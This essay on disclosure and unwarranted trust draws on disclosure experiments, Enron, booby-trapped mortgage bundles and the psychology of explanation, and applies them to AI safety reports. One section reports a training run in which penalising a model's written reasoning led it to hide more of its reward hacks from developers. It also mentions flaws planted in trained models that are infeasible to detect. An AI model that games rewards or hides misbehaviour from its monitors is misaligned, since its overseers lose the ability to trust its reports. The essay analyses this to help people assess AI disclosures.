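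In the laboratory, senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and senders who expected to benefit more from this withheld more. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average. When receivers learned the true number after every round, their mistake faded and behaviour moved towards full disclosure, as the theory predicts. Few people get such quick correction outside a laboratory, and someone who trusts a secretive company may wait years to find out whether that was wise.

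In *Complex Disclosure*, the same economists removed the option of silence, so senders had to report the truth but could choose how complicated to make it. The secret number was between 1 and 10, and the sender picked a report length between 1 and 20. A computer then generated that many whole numbers, positive and negative, which added up to the secret number. If the secret number was 2, the receiver might see a single 2 or a table of twenty numbers that added up to 2. The receiver had sixty seconds to guess. The main sessions involved 294 people aged 25 or under at a Harvard laboratory. They played thirty rounds, switched between the two roles at random, and after each round learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

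Unravelling should happen here as well. Senders with high numbers will want to report them simply, so receivers should take a complicated report as a sign of a low number. That gives senders with the next-highest numbers a reason to report simply too, and so on until only a sender with a 1 has no reason to. But senders kept using complicated reports. Most chose the maximum length of twenty when the number was 1 or 2, and a single number when it was 9 or 10.

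Complicated reports helped senders with low secret numbers. Receivers overestimated a 1 by an average of 1.18 and a 2 by 0.94, while they underestimated a 10 by only 0.40. If the worst possible payoff is set at zero, senders with a 2 could expect a payoff about 71% higher than if receivers had worked out every number. Over the thirty rounds, receivers reduced their overestimates for the most complicated reports by only about half.

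The receivers knew why senders made reports complicated. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked them what lengths they thought senders had chosen for each number, and their answers were close to the truth. For reports with fifteen or more numbers, a receiver who ignored the table and relied on these beliefs alone would have guessed about 2.5 on average, which is too pessimistic, since the true average was 3.7. The receivers' actual guesses, made after reading the reports, were too optimistic, averaging 4.2.

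To find out why, Jin and colleagues gave 160 of the subjects four sums of twenty numbers each, with a cash reward for correct answers. About 34% got all four right, and about 42% believed they had. The subjects judged other people's performance almost perfectly. Receivers who were overconfident in their own arithmetic would rely too much on the total they had worked out and give too little weight to the likelihood that a sender with a good number would have presented it simply.

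The gap between 34% and 42% is modest, and the evidence for overconfidence is inconclusive. Jin and colleagues could reproduce the receivers' guesses with a statistical model in which receivers were overconfident, but also with one in which they were completely naive about senders' motives. In the 2018 draft of *Complex Disclosure*, they favoured overconfidence because of what receivers had said about senders. In the version later published in *Management Science*, they conclude only that either overconfidence or naivety could be responsible.

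Adding up twenty numbers in a minute is very different from reading a safety report, which people can do more slowly or with help, though they also seldom learn the right answer afterwards. The experiment is still relevant because complicated reports misled receivers even though every report was true and complete and the receivers expected tricks. In the formula, an overconfident receiver overestimates d. Warning people that companies hide bad news in long documents may therefore do little good if each reader believes that they personally would find it.

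A long document is not always a sign of bad news. General Electric's annual report for 2014 ran to 257 pages, but a company of that size has a lot to report. Jin and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Perez-Richet and Prady on disclosures that a third party, such as a credit rating agency, has to certify. Even a good company may make such a disclosure needlessly complicated, because a certifier who finds it hard to understand may lower the standard for approval.

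### Estimating the detection probability

The formula is of little use without a value for d, which no one can find by looking at the disclosure. Jacovi, Miller and their co-authors propose testing whether trust is warranted by changing how trustworthy an AI is and seeing whether people's trust changes. This suggests a way to estimate d. Researchers could plant a serious fault in half the copies of a developer's safety report and distribute all the copies to readers at random. If people who read the faulty version are just as confident as the others, their confidence is unwarranted, however carefully they read. If a fifth of them notice the fault, d is about 0.2 for readers and faults of that kind. Researchers have run comparable experiments with explanations of AI decisions.

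Jacovi and Miller tie trust to a particular contract, meaning something specific the user expects of the AI. A translation program may keep a contract to translate accurately but break one to keep users' documents private. A planted fault should therefore breach the contract people care about, because readers who catch a wrong figure in a table of test scores may still miss a sign that the model deceives its users.

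Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Researchers can plant only faults they can think of, whereas an agent that wants to hide something will look for places no one would check. So an estimate of d from planted faults is probably too high for a cunning discloser, and the error is likely to grow with the discloser's ability.

This experiment would also miss the effect of deterrence. Suppose investors trust a fund because a fraudulent one would not have dared to publish its accounts. They would trust a doctored copy as much as the original, since they read neither, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that their confidence was unwarranted. To test their confidence fairly, the experimenter would have to check whether fraudulent funds publish less often than honest ones.

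### When looking good earns a reward

A detection probability can also fall after someone has measured it, particularly if disclosers are rewarded for looking good. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies the theory of signals to AI companies and argues that a company's declaration of good intentions signals them only if companies that make such declarations reliably behave better. This depends partly on how hard the signal is to fake and how much a company must give up to send it. Companies can send an undemanding signal without changing what they do, but one demanding enough to be convincing may put an honest company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Once companies know that a signal is rewarded, they may also learn to produce it without the conduct that used to accompany it.

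This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Rosenstock describes a simple evolutionary model in which each generation copies the previous one's strategies in proportion to their success. If companies with reassuring reports attract more customers, such reports will spread, even if no one has thought about why they work.

Training a neural network similarly strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This can include reward hacking, where the model gets a high score by a shortcut its developers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it partly to catch reward hacking. The written reasoning serves as a disclosure from the model to its developers.

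Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

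The penalty probably caused the change. In a comparable run after Google stopped the reasoning from being visible in training, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is only one small run, but Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The formula shows roughly how much confidence the developers lost. Suppose half of the model's solutions involve no hack, and a developer accepts any solution whose reasoning does not mention one. At the start of the run, the reasoning revealed 88.8% of hacks, so the developer could be 90% confident in an accepted solution. By the end, it revealed 63.6%, and the developer should have been only 73% confident. A developer who only counted how often the model mentioned hacking would have thought its behavior was improving.

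## Complete disclosures that hid what mattered

Finance is a fair place to test whether disclosing more fixes a misleading disclosure. The law requires listed companies to publish a great deal about themselves, and banks, funds and newspapers pay people to read it.

### What Enron told its investors

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, then the largest American company to do so. Much of the trouble involved special-purpose entities, which are companies set up to carry out a particular deal. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the findings of a committee of Enron's board, these entities appealed to Enron because it could keep their debts off its own balance sheet. To qualify, an entity had to be controlled by an independent owner who had put in at least 3% of the entity's assets.

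Schwarcz (2004), in *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity*, describes a typical deal. Enron gave an entity Enron shares in exchange for cash or a note, and the entity promised to cover Enron's losses on a particular investment. Suppose the investment lost $100 million while the entity held $150 million of Enron shares. Enron could report no loss, because an outsider apparently owed it the money. But the entity could pay only with Enron's shares, and Enron had also guaranteed the entity's value. If the shares lost half their value, the entity would have $75 million to cover the $100 million loss, and Enron would owe money on its guarantee. Enron's shares and its investments did fall together. Powers and colleagues believed that such deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

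Investors could have known that the deals existed. In a passage Schwarcz quotes, the board's committee found that the partnerships behind the deals, and their transactions with Enron, "all were disclosed to some extent in Enron's public filings". But it also found that the filings did not explain the deals clearly enough for a reader to understand what was going on. That was partly deliberate. According to CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the committee concluded that managers had "spent considerable time and effort" on telling shareholders as little as possible about the partnerships.

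Enron left some facts out of its filings. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran two of the partnerships and made at least $30 million from them, which Enron revealed only weeks before it collapsed. Accounting Today's *The 'Mystery' of Enron* mentions illegal side deals that Enron never disclosed. It also reports that prosecutors accused Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive, of secretly guaranteeing the partnerships against losses.

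### The readers who grew suspicious

Schwarcz thinks complexity explains Enron's poor disclosure better than fraud does. A short account of the deals would have left out what mattered, and a full one would have been too complex for even most professional investors to understand. Many of the directors who approved some of the deals apparently did not understand them either. Schwarcz objects that publishing both a short account and a full one would cost more without helping anyone who could not follow the full one.

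He instead proposes an extra rule that managers who arrange a deal too complex to disclose well should have no conflict of interest in it. This rule would have kept Fastow out of the partnerships without requiring investors to understand them.

A few outsiders became suspicious by reading what Enron published. In 1998 six business students at Cornell chose the company for a term project. They found signs that it might be manipulating its earnings, judged the shares overvalued at $48, and wrote "Sell" on the first page of a 23-page report, which the business school posted on its website. In July 2000, after a phone call from a contact in the investment world, Jonathan Weil, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal's Dallas bureau, went through the accounts and reported that much of Enron's profit consisted of estimated future gains. James Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a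 share price falls), read Weil's article and then Enron's filings, and bet against the company.

The blog post *Open Secrets* (2007) summarises an essay by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who argues that most or all of the information needed to see that Enron was at risk was already public, and that investors had too much information.

These readers are only a partial answer to Schwarcz. The students wrote before Fastow's two partnerships existed, so they must have been reacting to something else. Chanos told Congress in 2002 that his firm had read the footnotes about the partnerships over and over without working out how they affected Enron's finances, so even a capable and highly motivated reader could not understand them. But Chanos did not need to understand the deals to lose confidence in the company, and an unintelligible footnote about the finance chief's private partnerships was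 itself a reason for doubt.

Most professional readers had no such doubts, or kept quiet about them. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), all fifteen analysts who covered Enron for major Wall Street firms were recommending the shares when news of its financial misdeeds broke. Three weeks later, ten of the fifteen were still advising the public to buy, although Enron had by then lost its chief financial officer, announced an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and admitted that four and a half years of its results were wrong.

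Complexity cannot explain those ten analysts, since anyone could understand the bad news by then. The committee's staff pointed to a conflict of interest, since the analysts' employers wanted Enron's investment banking business. Credit rating agencies did not have that conflict, but they still rated Enron's debt a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy, which the staff blamed on a lack of diligence. The SEC had not reviewed any of the company's filings for the years after 1997. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee treats the affair as a failure of gatekeepers, the auditors, analysts and lawyers who stake their reputations on vouching for a company's information.

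A determined reader could find the warning signs, but acting on them was not obviously profitable, because the share price almost doubled in the two years after the students advised selling.

Enron is also an imperfect test of full disclosure, because its disclosure was incomplete and partly false. The columnist Joe Nocera made this point in a reply to Gladwell, quoted in Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007). Nocera says that executives hid the state of Enron's broadband business, and that investors could not have discovered the lie however closely they read the accounts.

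### How much an investor would have had to read

The disclosure documents for the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis could be accurate and still be too long to read. A residential mortgage-backed security pays investors from the payments on several thousand home loans. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, can pay them from many such securities, and a CDO-squared pays them from many CDOs.

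In the speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), the Bank of England's director for financial stability, estimated the reading involved. A mortgage-backed security came with about 200 pages of documents. A typical CDO contained 150 of these securities and had its own 300-page prospectus, for a total of 30,300 pages. A CDO-squared contained pieces of 125 CDOs and had another 300-page prospectus.

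Haldane put the total for a CDO-squared at more than a billion pages, but the calculation multiplies the length of each CDO's prospectus by the length of the documents beneath it instead of adding them. With Haldane's inputs, 125 CDOs at 30,300 pages each plus one more 300-page prospectus come to 3,787,800 pages. Overlap between the CDOs would reduce that total.

The corrected figure is still too many pages for a person to read. At a page a minute for forty hours a week, an investor would need an afternoon to read the documents for the simple security, about three months for the CDO, and more than thirty years for the CDO-squared. Schwarcz later extended his argument to this market, where commercial and investment banks lost many billions of dollars on securities they had not properly understood.

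When length is the only problem, software can solve it, since it can get through four million pages. But with some disclosures, someone could read and understand every word and still have no practical way to find the fault.

### How a seller can hide bad loans from a buyer who sees everything

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies a seller who knows which loans are bad, or "lemons", and buyers who do not. It shows that whether bundling loans protects buyers depends on who does the mixing. Bundling is usually thought to protect them because a few lemons make little difference to a large, mixed bundle.

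In a simplified case with invented numbers, a seller has 100,000 loans, 50 from each of 2,000 towns, and sorts them into 1,000 bundles of 100, with every loan in a bundle from a different town. An ordinary loan defaults half the time. A bundle pays its buyer a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default. About 50 usually do, and more than 65 defaults are very unlikely.

Now suppose that 60 of the towns are in serious trouble and that all 3,000 of their loans will default. The seller knows which towns they are, but buyers know only that some towns are probably in trouble. How each bundle performs depends on where the seller puts those loans.

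| Where the bad loans go | Expected number of bundles that fail, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| There are no bad loans | About 1 |
| 3 in every bundle | About 2 |
| 40 in each of 75 bundles, none in the rest | About 67 |

Spreading the bad loans evenly does almost no harm, but concentrating them makes most of the 75 bundles fail, because 40 certain defaults and about 30 ordinary ones take the count past 65. Arora and colleagues call the doctored bundles a "booby trap". The seller gains each time one fails, because it keeps whatever the loans earn beyond what it owes to buyers.

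The trap needs a smaller share of bad loans in larger bundles. The seller has to include enough bad loans to exceed the chance variation in defaults by a few times, and that variation grows only with the square root of the bundle's size. A bundle of 100 loans needs about 40 bad ones, but a bundle of 10,000 needs only about 400, or 4%.

Adding another layer makes the problem worse. Consider a CDO-squared that pays out unless more than 34 of the 1,000 bundles fail. If the seller spread the bad loans evenly, about two bundles will fail and the product is extremely safe, but if the seller set the trap, about 67 will fail and the buyer will almost certainly get nothing.

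### Why the buyer cannot find the trap

The buyer can see every contract, including which towns' loans are in which bundle. The contracts contain evidence of the trap, because the same 60 towns appear together in the same 75 bundles far more often than they would by chance. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of 60 towns for such a pattern and refuse to buy if one appeared, but the number of possible sets has 116 digits, which is far too many for a real buyer to check.

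At this size, a computer could find the doctored bundles in moments by comparing every pair, because two doctored bundles would share more than 25 towns, whereas two honest ones share about five by chance. The seller's trick works only in bigger portfolios, where there are enough bad towns that any two doctored bundles share few more towns than two honest ones do. Arora and colleagues examine this method and several cleverer ones, and identify a range of portfolios in which no known fast method finds the doctored bundles.

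Their argument that no fast method exists depends on an unproved conjecture, which they call the densest subgraph assumption. A portfolio can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each bundle, a dot for each town, and a line wherever a bundle contains a loan from a town. In an honest portfolio the lines are scattered at random, while a booby-trapped one has a patch where they are unusually dense. The conjecture is that, for suitable sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two kinds of diagram apart appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual definition of a feasible computation. The conjecture is about typical diagrams, not just a few exceptionally difficult ones.

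AI systems settled several famous questions about hard computations in October and November 2026, which raises the question of whether the conjecture still holds. The result closest to it is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Its failure means that a faster method exists, but not necessarily a feasible one. For example, a method that took 2 to the power of the square root of n steps would be faster than exponential, but would still need about 10^30 steps for a problem of size 10,000.

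Arora and colleagues never assumed the hypothesis, and its refutation does not give a polynomial-time way to find traps. It does remove some indirect support for the densest subgraph assumption, because Pasin Manurangsi used the hypothesis in 2017 to show that the densest patch in a diagram is hard even to approximate in the worst case. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), also concerns worst cases, and November's proof of VP ≠ VNP is about a different kind of calculation. A proof that P = NP would overturn the assumption, but that question remains open.

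### Limits of the result, and a way round it

Arora and colleagues use a very simple model, and their strongest results apply to bundles that pay all or nothing. Real CDOs mostly spread losses gradually, with junior investors losing money before senior ones. A trap still costs senior investors more than honest mixing would, but the difference is smaller. The analysis also describes what happens as portfolios grow, so it does not show how well a trap would have worked in a particular portfolio on sale in 2007.

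It also does not show that anyone set such a trap. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) notes that sellers appear to have put lemons into CDOs without buyers' knowledge before the 2008 crisis. They may have succeeded only because buyers did not look closely. In some versions of the model, buyers could not prove tampering even after the losses, which would make the theory hard to test against history.

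Honest sellers also lose money, because they have no simple way to prove that a portfolio contains no trap. In worked examples by Arora and colleagues, a seller with an average number of bad loans loses about 6.2% of the portfolio's full value to buyers' suspicion if it sells the loans unbundled. Bundling is supposed to relieve that suspicion, and it reduces the loss to about 2.3% if buyers can check the bundles, but raises it to 8.5% if they cannot.

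They mention that a trusted public authority could solve the problem by generating the random numbers that decide which loan goes into which bundle. The buyer would then only need to check that the seller had followed those numbers, which is easy. The contracts were already public, so this would give the buyer very little more to read, but it would make the contracts far easier to assess.

### Completeness and assessability

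The booby-trapped portfolio shows that a disclosure can be complete even if its audience can't test it. Every contract is public and accurate, and Arora and colleagues point out that the trap can persist even in a fully transparent market with all trades on a public exchange. The tax office's sealed audit rule shows that a disclosure can also be testable without being complete. So the first of the five questions, whether a disclosure is complete, is independent of the fourth, whether its audience can test it.

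The same limit applies to AI. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a trained model can contain a flaw that is infeasible to find, even with full access to the model.

These results describe what a skilled and dishonest discloser could do, but most disclosures are not designed to mislead. Schwarcz notes that legitimate deals worth trillions of dollars use special-purpose entities, and that they are complicated because they have to satisfy tax, bankruptcy, accounting and securities rules all at once. He compares fraudulent complexity to three-card monte, a street swindle that depends on confusing the player, and honest complexity to quantum mechanics, which is difficult by nature. When a disclosure is honest but difficult, more detail can raise the detection probability considerably. For example, if a water company adds the address and date of every sample, its readings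 become longer, but customers can notice if their street has never been tested.

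## Why people feel reassured by what they cannot assess

Many readers are more confident after reading a disclosure, even when they cannot check it. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several explanations, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### The feeling of clarity

One explanation concerns the moment when people stop asking questions. Nguyen (2021), in *The seductions of clarity*, argues roughly as follows:

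1. People face far more questions than they can investigate, so they need a quick signal that they have thought about something enough.
2. One signal they commonly use is clarity, the feeling of understanding something. Confusion makes them keep going, and clarity lets them stop.
3. People can have this feeling without understanding anything.
4. So anyone who can produce the feeling in others can end their inquiry before they find the flaws.

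The first premise is hard to dispute. In a later lecture, *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen lists things he didn't look into that week, including a new brand of children's vitamins and the background of a doctor at a walk-in clinic. Skipping these was sensible, because someone who investigated everything would have time for nothing else. Limited minds can swap one shortcut for another, but they can't do without shortcuts, and every shortcut sometimes fails. Nguyen avoids alcohol with attractive labels because he thinks companies with good designers care more about marketing than about the drink. The rule works fairly well, but for years it made him miss an excellent local rye whose distiller had an artist sibling. If enough buyers adopted the rule, marketing companies would start printing plain labels.

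Nguyen takes his account of real understanding from the philosophy of science. Someone who understands a system grasps how its parts connect, and can use that to predict what it will do, classify new cases and explain it to others. Suppose a water company publishes a map that marks every street green, for safe. A customer can look up any address and explain the map to a neighbour, which feels much like understanding. But a customer who understood the company's testing could also say which streets might turn red if the company took its samples at kitchen taps instead of at the treatment works. The map doesn't help with that, and the customer may never notice, because nothing on it is puzzling.

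Dishonest authors have an advantage here because their accounts only have to be coherent, while honest accounts have to fit the facts, which are often untidy. Nguyen got the idea from his mother, who told him that fast food tasted better than her cooking because it did not have to be nourishing.

The same thing can happen when nobody is dishonest. A university where Nguyen once worked linked students' test scores to official learning outcomes, such as critical thinking. Its database then passed the results up to the department's outcomes, and from there to the university's "Core Values". Staff could easily trace a connection from a multiple-choice test to the university's mission. Nguyen worries that this ease stops people from asking whether the numbers measure a good education.

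The evidence for the second premise is indirect. Nguyen cites experiments on a simpler feeling, the ease of taking something in. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or appears in a more legible font. Ease is a useful guide to truth for people who meet more true statements than false ones. But believing a legible sentence is very different from abandoning an important investigation, and Nguyen describes his view as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

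*Hostile Epistemology* adds that it doesn't really matter whether clarity is the right signal, since limited minds must use some signal and others can exploit whichever one they use. That claim is easier to accept but predicts less, because it gives no reason to expect a clear disclosure to reassure people more than a muddled one.

The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by their predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a scientific community working over generations, but not a person who has to decide something today. A regulator with staff and a laboratory could probably follow Trout's advice, even if the people it protects could not.

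### The illusion of explanatory depth

There is better evidence for the third premise, that people can feel they understand something when they don't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and cylinder locks. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They found much less of it for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots.

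People may confuse what they can see with what they know. Someone holding a zip can watch the teeth close, so they may not notice that they couldn't explain how it works without looking at it. A reader looking at a diagram of a company's safety procedures might make the same mistake.

Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also makes people less sure that they understand unrelated things. This complicates the usual interpretation, which is that people discover a particular gap in their knowledge. People who become less sure that they understand helicopters after failing to explain a zip can't have found a gap in what they know about helicopters, and may just have become more modest.

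*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the same illusion about their own explanations.

Readers can test their understanding of a disclosure by trying to write down how it shows what it is supposed to show. This may well lower their confidence, but it gives them no new way to check the disclosure.

People also seem to borrow a feeling of understanding from others. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a light source, without explaining them. People told that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher than people told that scientists did not yet understand it. The difference disappeared when the scientists were said to be keeping their explanation secret.

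The secrecy result is relevant to disclosure because none of the subjects saw an explanation. The difference came from believing that one was available. Publishing a technical report might therefore make people feel that they understand a system better even if they never open the report. This is a guess, because Sloman and Rabb asked people about their understanding, not about their confidence in whoever published the information.

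Relying on what other people know is often sensible. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil attributes much of the success of science to scientists handing explanatory work over to one another. The mistake is to count other people's knowledge as one's own. People who think they understand the chemistry have no reason to ask whether the chemist is any good, as they could if they knew they were relying on one.

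### Obscurity from a respected source

Some readers know they have not understood a text and are impressed anyway. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, writes that readers of intellectual gurus too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". People generally expect a respected author to be worth the effort. They blame an unknown writer for a passage they struggle with, but if the writer is famous, they may blame themselves and conclude that the idea must be very deep.

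Sperber argues that this can escalate in a group. Each admirer takes the others' admiration as further evidence of the guru's depth, although none of them has understood the text either. A disclosure by a famous laboratory could gain a reputation for rigour in the same way, with each commentator relying on the others.

Sperber's paper offers an explanation but no experiment. The nearest test is *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012). Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults online, all of whom reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Each read two abstracts from real papers, one about food-sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of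 the research from 0 to 100.

Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence contained an equation and mentioned "sequential effects", which had nothing to do with either study. On average, the extra sentence raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points.

| Field of degree | Number of readers | Average change in rating |
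|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The equation did not impress readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. There was no clear effect among the medical graduates either, but there were only sixteen of them, too few to draw a conclusion. Experience of reading research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than a hundred reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

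The effect is real but small compared with the differences between readers, whose changes in rating had a standard deviation of 21 points. Eriksson did not test whether science graduates were immune because of their training in mathematics or because of something else about them. He cites a similar study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. That fits the idea that relevant knowledge protects people. If it does, technical material in a disclosure will tend to impress the readers who cannot judge it.

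Eriksson varied the abstracts' content but not their authors, so his experiment does not show that a guru's reputation matters. Perhaps mathematics has enough prestige to impress readers without it.

*Epistemic vigilance* (2010), which Sperber co-wrote, argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. This is compatible with his paper discussed above. A vigilant reader can ask whether a message makes sense and whether its source is reliable, but a reader who cannot understand the message can judge it only by the source's reputation.

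Sperber's and Nguyen's accounts are in some tension, since Sperber has readers impressed by obscurity and Nguyen has them impressed by clarity. Together they could explain why any document is reassuring, and they would be very hard to refute if each didn't also rule something out. If Sperber is right, an obscure text should not impress people who have no reason to respect its source. If Nguyen is right, people should keep asking questions about a text that puzzles them. Both effects could also occur in one disclosure. A pension fund might publish a two-page summary that makes most savers feel they understand the fund, with a 300-page actuarial annex that impresses the savers who know they don't understand it.

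### Reasons that contain no information

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but conveys no information. The term comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which examined how often people respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content.

In their best-known experiment, someone approached 120 people about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour counted as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if they had more.

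| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed (9 of 15) | 93% agreed (14 of 15) | 94% agreed (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% agreed (6 of 25) | 24% agreed (6 of 25) | 42% agreed (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but made no difference for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people habitually grant small favours that come with a reason, and start paying attention to the reason when the favour will take some effort.

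Langer and colleagues also posted a pointless five-question survey to doctors in Manhattan and to people picked from the telephone directory. When the covering letter followed what the researchers took to be a familiar pattern, such as a polite request with a signature, 55% of doctors returned the survey, compared with 32% when it did not. The people from the directory returned it less often when the letter followed the familiar pattern (20%) than when it did not (37%). The researchers suggested that these people were probably used to different kinds of letter. That may be true, but the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

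The copier experiment is famous, but its evidence is weak. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), points out that the groups were small. For small favours, the whole effect of the empty reason comes down to five people out of fifteen, a difference of 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. With small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of about 11 points, and the real reason raised it to 62.5%. Gelman concludes that data this noisy cannot support the confidence with which people cite the effect, though he does not conclude that the effect is false.

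Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had little success. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) tested different reasons for asking to go first at a copying machine. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original results, though they were not exact repeats because Folkes changed some of the wording. Langer and her co-authors replied that nothing in these studies contradicted their position that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not."

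The consultancy Irrational Labs describes a 2018 trial by Heino and colleagues, who texted teenagers every morning to remind them to wear a motion sensor. Some of the messages gave a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The teenagers who received reasons wore the sensor no more than those who did not.

Even if the copier effect is real, it is about agreeing to a request, which is different from trusting the person who makes it. A person can let a stranger use the copier without forming any opinion of them.

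Empty reasons failed with large favours, but those favours were large because of the effort they demanded on the spot. The disclosures that matter most concern large risks, yet they can demand very little effort. Agreeing to a bank's new terms takes one click, however much money is at stake, so it may be more like the small favour. No one has shown this, but it would be a mistake to assume that people examine a reason carefully just because its subject is important.

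The computer scientist Adrian Weller applied the copier experiment to AI in *Transparency* (2017), where he worries that a company might "provide an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this worry in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a diet app that told users it needed their age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account".

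Weller has a second worry, which does not depend on the copier experiment. A decision can have many true explanations, and a company can choose the one that suits it. Suppose an insurer raises a customer's premium partly because of a recent claim and partly because its software predicts that the customer won't shop around. The insurer will probably mention only the claim. That explanation is true and informative, but it leaves out the prediction, which would have sent the customer to a competitor.

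### What a deceiver adds

None of these mechanisms requires anyone to lie. Nobody designs a zip to make people think they understand it, and a sincere scholar can be admired for being obscure. An honest company that publishes a clear summary, or a technical report open to all, may gain more confidence from people than it has given them reason for. Even the empty reason given at the copier was true. Weller's selected explanation is the only case in which someone chooses what to say for its effect, and it contains nothing false.

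However, a deceiver can use all of them on purpose. Nguyen calls an environment epistemically hostile if it exploits people's mental shortcuts, whether or not anyone means it to. He compares a minefield, which someone laid, with Mars, which is deadly to humans by accident. He puts some food companies between the two, because they try out recipes, keep whatever sells, and end up exploiting a weakness for sugar and salt without having planned to. The reassuring reports that spread in Rosenstock's model because they attract customers also belong in this middle group.

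These mechanisms can all work as well for an untrustworthy agent as for a trustworthy one, and some may work better for the untrustworthy one. Suppose a clear summary persuades 70 in 100 readers when an honest company writes it, and 80 in 100 when a dishonest company does, because the dishonest company can leave out awkward facts. A reader who was 50% confident that the company was honest should be only about 47% confident after finding the summary persuasive, so in this case feeling reassured is slight evidence against the company.

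Nguyen suggests that people should learn to distrust ideas that are too satisfying, as many have learned to distrust food that is too delicious. This might help for a while, but it has the same weakness as his rule about labels. Deceivers can learn to write less smoothly, and readers will reject some honest companies that took care to be intelligible, as O'Neill asks.

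## Experiments on AI disclosures, trust and judgement

Researchers have also tested how people respond to disclosures about AI systems. In most of these experiments, researchers show participants an AI's answers or decisions, vary what else participants learn about the AI, and ask them to rate how much they trust it.

A rise in trust is hard to interpret on its own because the system may deserve it. It helps to know whether people also became better at telling the system's right decisions from its wrong ones, and whether they would have trusted a worse system less. Researchers can test the second question directly only by changing the system as well as the disclosure, and few have done so.

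In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a diet app and found that they produced about as much trust as real ones. However, the experiment had only 30 participants and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Most later studies have had more participants, and some have used systems with faults that the researchers had built in or already knew about.

### Accurate details about an unfair model

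A model can be discriminatory and useless and still have high accuracy. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built one from the records of 20,000 people who took the bar exam, which qualifies American lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. The model ignored grades and test scores and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because nearly all candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

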